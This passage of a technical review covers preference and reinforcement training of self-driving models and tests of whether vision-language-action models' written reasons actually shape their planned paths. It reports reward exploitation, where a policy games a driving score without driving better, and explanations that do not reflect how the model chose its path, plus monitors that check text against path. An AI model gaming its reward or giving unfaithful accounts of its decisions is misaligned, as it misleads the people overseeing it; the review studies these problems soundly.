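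| Model | Driving data | Reward in reinforcement learning | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | WOD-E2E, CoVLA | RFS | 7.986 |
| HMVLM | WOD-E2E | None | 7.736 |
| AutoVLA | WOD-E2E, nuPlan, nuScenes | ADE | 7.556 |

Xu and colleagues, who built the dataset, conclude that reinforcement learning helps most when the reward matches the test score. The table can't establish this, because the models also differ in their driving data and in the written explanations they learned from. HMVLM, which was trained without reinforcement learning, beat AutoVLA, so something other than the reward must have mattered.

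Training on raters' preferences improved Poutine's score only slightly. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, first trained their model by imitation on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan (the CoVLA dataset) and 11 hours of Waymo's rare events, with captions that a larger model had written. They then applied GRPO to 479 frames that raters had graded. This reinforcement learning step raised the model's RFS on the test set from 7.91 to 7.99. It therefore accounts for about 0.08 of Poutine's 0.43-point lead over AutoVLA, and Poutine would have come first without it.

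The imitation stage made a larger difference. On the validation set, the imitation-trained model scored 8.12, compared with 7.95 when trained without the Japanese driving data and 7.94 without the captions. The paths recorded in Waymo's logs scored 8.13. By the raters' standard, then, imitation had already brought the model level with the recorded driving before it trained on any human grades.

### Learning the scoring rule

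Poutine was not trained on the test frames, so its final gain isn't simple memorisation. But a policy trained on RFS can raise its score by driving better or by exploiting the formula, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two ways to exploit it. A path can stray between the two moments used to calculate RFS without lowering the score, and because only the best match counts, a policy can specialise in whichever highly graded path is easiest to fit.

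The paper's remedy is a different reward for training, which checks the plan every second and averages over the graded paths:

$$
\widetilde R_a=\sum_p \frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}\,y_p\,d_{p,a}.
$$

Here $y_p$ is the raters' grade for path $p$, and $d_{p,a}$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the plan moves away from that path at checkpoint $a$. A larger $\tau$ gives highly graded paths more weight. The weights depend only on the grades, so they stay the same when the policy's plan changes.

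The averaging may bring back an old problem, though. Suppose a traffic cone lies in the road, and raters give 10 to each of two paths, one passing 1.2 metres to its left and the other 1.2 metres to its right. Assume that $d$ falls off as it does in RFS, that the sideways tolerance is one metre, and that the third path's weight is negligible. A plan that follows the left path gets a reward of about 5.2, because it matches only one of the two. A plan that drives straight over the cone gets 6.3, because it is fairly close to both. Ordinary RFS would correctly rank the left path higher, giving it 10 and the plan that hits the cone 6.3.

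### Drive My Way: one driver at a time

All these methods train one policy for everybody. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to fit the policy to each driver. Thirty drivers filled in a questionnaire about their background and driving history, then drove 20 scenarios in CARLA with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers trained one network to summarise the questionnaires and another to summarise the drives, so that each driver's two summaries became similar to each other and different from everyone else's. The driving policy receives the questionnaire summary and is trained with GRPO, using a reward for acting as that driver did, so a new driver only has to fill in the questionnaire.

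The researchers used 25 drivers for training and kept five for testing. They report results for two drivers from each set. Ten evaluators rated how closely the car's driving resembled each driver's own, from 1 to 10. Separately, the researchers grouped drivers by style and counted how often the car's driving landed in the right group.

| Driver | Similarity rating | Drives in the right style group |
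|---|---|---|
| D1, in training | 8.7 | 92% |
| D2, in training | 8.3 | 92% |
| D3, unseen | 7.8 | 83% |
| D4, unseen | 8.0 | 83% |

An earlier method, which represents each person by a preference for speed or comfort, received ratings of 3.9 and 3.5 for the two unseen drivers. The comparison is encouraging but small. There were three test routes in each of four scenario types, so 83% is ten drives out of 12. Being classified in the right group also shows only that the car drove like that type of driver.

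The study also measured resemblance rather than preference, and passengers in several simulator studies wanted more caution than they showed as drivers.

### When people disagree

Li and colleagues acknowledge that human labels can be subjective and inconsistent. The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a single shared score, and DPO can turn a narrow majority into a near-certainty. If 60% of people want the car to pull out around a stopped van, 40% want it to wait, and the reference policy gives both options equal probability, a policy trained by DPO with $\beta=1$ pulls out 60% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the value DriveDPO uses, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the car pulls out 98% of the time. A policy that always takes its most likely path would pull out every time.

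Personalisation avoids this for passengers, because each can have their own setting. But it doesn't help the driver behind the car or the pedestrian in front of it, who have to accept whatever the passenger chose. In all of these studies, the labels came from annotators, drivers, rules or software, and none came from the other road users in the scene.

### Preferences that put others at risk

Drive My Way also accepts spoken-style requests such as "I'm late for work". GPT-5 converts each kind of request into weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, and experts review the weights. An aggressive request gives more weight to efficiency and lets the car come closer to a collision before the safety term penalises it. On Bench2Drive, the car finished 67% of routes successfully with aggressive requests and 72% with conservative ones. In emergency-braking scenes, an aggressive request lowered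 driver D1's Driving Score from 95 to 84, but there were so few routes that a single collision could account for the drop. The other three drivers' scores fell by only one or two points.

Wang and colleagues cap the weights for each style, so a passenger can't switch safety off altogether. Following passengers' preferences is easier to defend within such limits. A passenger can reasonably choose a longer gap or a gentler turn, but wanting to roll through a stop sign isn't a good reason for the car to do it. Someone still has to decide where the limits lie, and they can't be set from a dataset of preferences if the people who supplied it like to speed.

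### The missing reason

A preference label records which path is better but not why, so, like a recorded drive, it can't rule out causal confusion. Yang, Wang and colleagues describe CPO++, a method designed to prevent this confusion by altering what the model perceives and how it reasons during preference training, so that accidental associations are less likely to decide the outcome. TrajHF, DriveDPO, TakeAD, VL-DPO, Poutine and Drive My Way were evaluated by driving scores or human ratings. None of the six studies removed a pedestrian from the scene to test whether the preferred plan depended on one.

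## Does a policy that explains itself in words act on its explanation?

Vision-language-action (VLA) models write out reasons for their driving, such as stopping because a pedestrian is in the crosswalk, which recordings and preference labels lack. In experiments, editing these reasons changed the path that some models planned, but much less than blanking the cameras did. Learning to write reasons may still improve a model's driving, even if the finished model makes little use of them.

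### From images to words to a path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a VLA model that plans in three steps. A vision network converts recent images from two front cameras into tokens. A language model takes in those tokens and the car's recent motion, and writes a sentence or two about what the car should do and why. A smaller diffusion network, the action decoder, then produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds as 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second, giving the car's acceleration and how sharply it turns. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the text.

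The decoder receives more than the words. It can also draw on the language model's stored results for the images and the car's motion. If $x$ stands for all these inputs, $c$ for the text and $a$ for the path, the model's probabilities are

$$
p(c,a\mid x)=p(c\mid x)\,p(a\mid c,x).
$$

Because $x$ appears in the last factor, the path can come straight from the images. If changing $c$ does not change that factor, the text has no effect on the driving.

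*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each part of the language model in Alpamayo-1.5, a later version, matters for writing the text and for planning the path. The two rankings largely agreed in the earlier layers but differed in roughly the last third. In those later layers, the parts that mattered for the text worked mainly on words, while those that mattered for the path also used images and the car's past motion. Information can therefore reach the path without passing through the explanation.

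### Why words might help in rare situations

A fallen tree across the lane appears in very few recordings, so behaviour cloning has little to copy. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain the appeal of reasoning. A language model has learned about trees, lanes and road markings from huge amounts of ordinary text and images. It could work out that the next lane is clear and that the dashed line allows the car to cross, even if no recorded driver did so. *Alpamayo-R1* adds that engineers can read the text, grade it during training, and check it against the path while the car drives.

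Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its path. If a model's written explanation for changing lanes is a tree, and that explanation is faithful, the model should stay in its lane when somebody edits the tree out of the image. A model could drive better after learning to write such explanations and still choose its path in some other way.

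### Labelling the cause of a decision

To train a model to write reasons, NVIDIA needed recordings with reasons attached. Existing datasets contained vague advice, such as to be cautious, and irrelevant remarks about sunny weather. Some gave causes that the driver could not yet have known about, because the labeller had watched the whole video.

NVIDIA's "chain-of-causation" labels have a stricter form. The labeller picks a moment about half a second before the driver changes what the car is doing, then chooses from a fixed list at most one decision about speed, such as yielding, and at most one about steering, such as a lane change. The causes must be visible in the two seconds before that moment. In a finished label, for example, the car might move slightly to the right because construction barriers block the left side of its lane.

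People labelled some of the dataset's 700,000 clips, and GPT-5 and similar models labelled most of them. GPT-5 also graded the labels and rated their cause-and-effect reasoning far above that of free-form text. Human graders agreed with GPT-5's grades 92% of the time.

These labels are observers' explanations, since nobody asked the drivers why they acted. The labeller sees what the driver did next and looks for a visible cause. If the driver slowed because of a honk, the label may name a parked van instead, and a model trained on it will learn to give the wrong reason.

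### Rewarding agreement between words and path

Alpamayo-R1's training has three stages. It first learns to output driving paths, then to imitate the chain-of-causation texts together with the recorded human paths. The last stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, which compares several outputs for the same scene.

The reward has three parts. Another AI model grades the text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label. A rule-based check gives 1 if the path matches the text in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise, for example if the text describes braking but the path speeds up. The third part penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path.

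NVIDIA tested these rewards on a small version with half a billion parameters:

| Training | Distance from human path | Text grade | Agreement of text and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for text | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for text and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus rewards for text, agreement and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

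Rewarding only the text improved the explanations, but they matched the path less often. Adding a reward for agreement between the text and the path fixed this, as expected when agreement is trained directly. But a model can earn that reward without using its text to plan, by describing the path it would have chosen anyway.

Foutter and colleagues call agreement between a policy's explanation and its driving necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes, with an annotator judging whether each text fitted the image. After reinforcement learning, the model often planned a path closer to the human's even where its text had not improved or had got worse. They propose a second model, Pinocchio, which checks whether the text agrees with the path, whether it fits the scene, and whether each step follows from the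 last. A policy trained with Pinocchio was 1.6 times as responsive to artificially edited, unusual scenes as an existing policy. But Pinocchio evaluates only the finished text and path, so it can't rule out that the policy never used its explanation.

### What Alpamayo-R1 gained from reasoning

*Alpamayo-R1* compares models trained on the same clips with and without written reasons. Each model proposed six paths, and the researchers measured how far the closest one was from the human driver's path over six seconds. On difficult scenes, this error was 0.99 metres without reasoning and 0.87 with it, a reduction of about 12%. A third model listed manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate", without giving causes. Its error was 0.93 metres, so about half of the improvement came from naming the action.

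The researchers ran 75 difficult scenes in closed loop in AlpaSim, the simulator that reconstructs real streets. The share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, with reported uncertainties of 3 and 2 percentage points. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scene and well within the uncertainty. When the researchers counted only the close encounters that were the car's fault, the average distance between incidents hardly changed (0.86 and 0.87 kilometres).

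Reasoning therefore seems to have helped the model plan in difficult scenes and stay on the road, but the evidence that it prevented conflicts with other road users is weak. One model was trained to write reasons and also wrote them while driving, and the other did neither, so the gain could come from the training, the writing or both.

### Senna-2: matching the plan to the decision

*Senna-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate models. A vision-language model decides whether to accelerate, decelerate, keep speed or stop, and chooses a direction, such as turning left. It doesn't have to give a reason. A decision adapter passes these choices, along with some of the language model's internal results, to a diffusion planner that draws the path.

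The planner doesn't always follow the decision. In one example from the earlier system, Senna, the language model correctly chose to decelerate, but the planner reacted too late and the car hit the vehicle ahead. Senna-2's training therefore has three stages:

1. Both models learn from about 10,000 hours of human driving.
2. Software converts each planned path back into a decision, such as "decelerate". If this differs from the language model's decision, both models train on what the human did. If the two agree, they skip the example.
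3. The system drives in reconstructed streets. Training shortens paths that risk a collision and lengthens those that are needlessly slow, then teaches the language model to choose the decision that fits the corrected path.

Agreement between the decision and the path rose from 0.64 for Senna to 0.76 for Senna-2, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The share of test clips with an at-fault collision fell from 11.1% to 7.7%.

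The results after each stage suggest that agreement was not the main reason for the fall in collisions. The second stage raised agreement from 0.70 to 0.76 and lowered at-fault collisions from 14.4% to 11.8%. The third lowered collisions to 7.7%, while agreement stayed at 0.76. In that last stage, the language model also learns to name whatever the corrected path does, so the words follow the driving.

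Song, Chen and colleagues give one direct example of a decision controlling the car. On an empty simulated road, they fixed the decision at "accelerate", "keep" or "decelerate" for the whole drive, and the car's speed changed accordingly. This is stronger evidence than an agreement score that the decision influences the driving, but it comes from one easy scene and one-word commands.

### Editing a model's own explanation

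The October 2026 study *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* applied the same idea to full explanations. The researchers let a model write its text, changed the text, and had the model plan again from the same images. They tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-1.5 and a version of Alpamayo-R1 that, according to the study, had not had reinforcement learning. They made five kinds of edit:

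- Rewrite: another language model changes the decision, for example from moving left around a truck to moving right.
- Negate: a fixed template cancels the decision, so that a text about stopping for a pedestrian now describes a clear road.
- Swap: the decision comes from a different scene.
- Filler: meaningless characters replace the text.
- Delete: the model gets no text at all.

A model might react to unfamiliar wording rather than to a new meaning. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text, keeping its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

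$$
\Delta_T(s)=d_T(s)-d_{\text{paraphrase}}(s).
$$

Here $d_T(s)$ is the average distance between the path planned in scene $s$ after edit $T$ and the path planned from the original text. If a rewrite moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres.

To judge whether such a number is large, the researchers measured how far each model's path moved when they blanked the cameras. Alpamayo-1.5's path moved 3.28 metres. The rewrite moved it 0.64 metres more than the paraphrase did, or 19.5% of the blanking effect. The table gives the other results in the same form. The two Alpamayo models drove in scenes from an NVIDIA dataset, ORION in nuScenes scenes, and AutoVLA in both.

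| Model and scenes | Rewrite | Negate | Swap | Filler | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 6.8% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 17.1% | 25.9% |
| AutoVLA, nuScenes | 8.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 16.6% | 19.0% |
| ORION, nuScenes | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 8.0% | 7.4% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to a changed decision. For ORION, this is partly because its planner receives a summary from inside the language model instead of the written words. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. It has the same design as Alpamayo-R1 but has had reinforcement learning, which suggests that this stage can strengthen the link between text and path.

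Alpamayo-1.5 planned much the same path without its explanation. Deleting the text moved the path hardly any further than paraphrasing it did, although a false explanation could mislead the model. The simplest interpretation is that the model's own text mostly repeats information the decoder already gets from the images and the car's motion.

### What the blanking comparison can't measure

The percentages don't measure how fully a model followed the edited text. If the text changes from moving half a metre left within the lane to moving half a metre right, a car that followed it completely would shift by at most one metre, less than a third of Alpamayo-1.5's blanking effect. But if the text changes from braking to driving on at 8 metres per second, the car should end up tens of metres further along. The same 0.64 metres could mean that the model followed the new text almost completely or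 hardly at all, depending on the edit. The measure also ignores whether the path moved in the direction the new text described.

An average can hide scenes in which the text has no effect. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave models contradictory explanations in one scene, and Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed the same every time. That is only one scene, but *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) cites a separate benchmark in the CARLA simulator, which found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning does influence its actions, while ORION's doesn't.

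Chembu and colleagues also tested whether models that are better at answering questions about causes plan more accurate paths. Across 13 models, they found almost no correlation ($r=-0.1$). Alpamayo-1.5's path error was among the lowest, but it answered 37% of the questions correctly, below the 46% expected from guessing. Answers in the wrong format counted as mistakes, so the 37% may understate its ability.

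### Saying "left" and ending up on the right

The October study also compared each model's unedited text with its path. In scenes where the text described a move to the left or right, it checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 nuScenes scenes and 66 of 74 NVIDIA scenes. The match rate was close to chance for Alpamayo-1.5 (71 of 155 scenes) and Alpamayo-R1 (59 of 121).

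Text and path can agree without either influencing the other, so these results don't necessarily contradict the editing test, in which Alpamayo-1.5 responded to its text and AutoVLA mostly didn't. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, and if that instruction is to turn left, both the text and the path can follow from it.

Alpamayo-1.5's low score may have a less worrying explanation, because the side on which a path ends depends on the road as well as the manoeuvre. On a bend of radius $R$, a car that stays in its lane for a distance $s$ moves sideways by about $s^2/2R$. At 10 metres per second, it covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, so on a gentle left bend with a radius of 500 metres it ends up about $64^2/1000=4.1$ metres to the left of its original heading. If the model's text describes moving half a metre right to avoid a barrier, and the car does exactly that, it still ends up 3.6 metres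 to the left, and the test counts this as a contradiction.

Small moves of this kind are common in Alpamayo's vocabulary. NVIDIA's labels include the "in-lane nudge", a temporary shift that never crosses a lane line. After a nudge, the car may have returned to the middle of its lane before the path ends. If most of the texts describe nudges and roads bend left as often as right, even a perfectly consistent model would score about 50% on the test. The endpoints fit this explanation, since the typical "left" and "right" paths of Alpamayo-1.5 ended only a centimetre apart. AutoVLA's ended 7 metres apart, as they would if its texts mostly described turns at junctions.

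Yu, Feng and Elbaum measured paths relative to the lane instead. They collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim and checked them by hand. In 50 pairs, the text was unreliable, usually because it described something that wasn't there, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. The path matched the text in 74 of the other 100. Automatic checks detected mismatches better when given the path relative to the lane as well as the raw coordinates.

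The 74% can't simply replace the October study's 46%, because it covers speed as well as steering and leaves out unreliable texts. But it suggests that the endpoint test greatly exaggerates the disagreement. A mismatch in 26 of 100 cases is still a lot for a model whose text is supposed to explain its driving.

Mismatches can also warn of an unsafe path. The path was unsafe in 7 of the 26 mismatched cases and in 2 of the 74 matched ones. A monitor could therefore use the text to detect some bad plans even if the text didn't influence the path, though Yu, Feng and Elbaum found that false alarms were common.

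The October study's last test removed an object that a model had named as important, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images. The models' new explanations never mentioned the missing object. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would move right because of a truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would move left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. The study doesn't report how many such cases it found, so they show only that the explanation can respond to the scene while the path doesn't. Alpamayo-1.5's plans had also hardly changed in the earlier tests that removed pedestrians.

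### The case that reasoning is a by-product

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) go further in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, arguing that current training makes a model's reasoning a by-product that plays no part in planning. They call this the reasoning–planning decoupling hypothesis. To test it, they took about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, had GPT-4.1 write an explanation for each human path, and trained versions of the same model with different information. In the table, "motion data" means written descriptions of the car's speed, past positions and route.

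| Information in training and use | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, motion data and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.2% |
| Images and motion data | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.6% |
| Motion data only | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.5% |
| Images and reasoning | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.6% |

Removing the reasoning made almost no difference, and neither did removing the cameras as well. Removing the motion data lowered both scores sharply.

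Other tests gave a similar result. When the researchers replaced the decision in the model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, the closed-loop score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. They also mirrored the car's past sideways movement in the motion data, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The path then switched sides, but the text still gave the correct direction for the scene in every case they inspected.

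These models clearly planned by continuing the car's past motion, which is the copycat problem again. But a model without cameras scored as well as the others on this test, so the test can't measure the value of reasoning about what the cameras show. The paths covered only three seconds, during which continuing the current motion is often right. The main comparison also has no version given only images, so it doesn't show whether reasoning helps once the motion shortcut is gone.

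Song, Huai and colleagues tested whether adding reinforcement learning would connect the text to the path, and found that it didn't. Their rewards covered position, speed and the format of the answer, but not whether the text matched the path, so this doesn't show that a reward for matching the two, like NVIDIA's, would also fail.

The October study argues that comparing separately trained models can't show whether one finished model uses its text. That is a fair criticism of the table, but the test with swapped decisions used one finished model. That test is limited because Song, Huai and colleagues reported only the overall score, which could stay the same even if many individual paths changed.

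### Why NVIDIA found a gain and Song, Huai and colleagues didn't

The two sets of results conflict less than the claims do. On NVIDIA's ordinary test scenes, reasoning reduced the error over three seconds from 0.262 to 0.254 metres, or 3%. On difficult scenes, it reduced the error over six seconds by about 12%. A three-second test of mostly easy driving might not have shown the benefit.

Reasoning could also be functional but not faithful, if it helps during training but has little influence on the driving afterwards. To write that barriers block the lane, a model has to detect the barriers, and the path decoder can then use the same image features directly. Similarly, Codevilla and colleagues' policy drove better when it also predicted the car's speed from images, although it didn't use the prediction to steer. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models,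 notes that a faster model may keep the performance gained from training on reasoning but lose the link between reasoning and action.

An experiment could test whether the content of explanations improves driving or whether practice at writing text is enough. Engineers would train one model with correct explanations, one with explanations shuffled between scenes, and one without any. All three would drive in closed loop through rare situations in which a model without cameras fails. If only correct explanations improved the driving, their content would matter in training, because the model with shuffled explanations would have had the same practice at writing text.

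The model trained on correct explanations would then drive the same scenes with its own text, a paraphrase, filler, a false explanation or no text. If it drove equally well without text, the benefit would have come from training, and the car could skip the writing, which takes 70 of its 99 milliseconds. If it drove worse with filler than with its own text, the words would be helping it drive. Another test would remove the object named in the text from the scene. If the model had named the real cause, it should stop mentioning the object and plan as if the road were clear.

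Deleting the text barely changed Alpamayo-1.5's path, which suggests a benefit from training. But the October study measured only how far the path moved, not whether the car drove worse, and it didn't select scenes where reasoning was likely to be needed.
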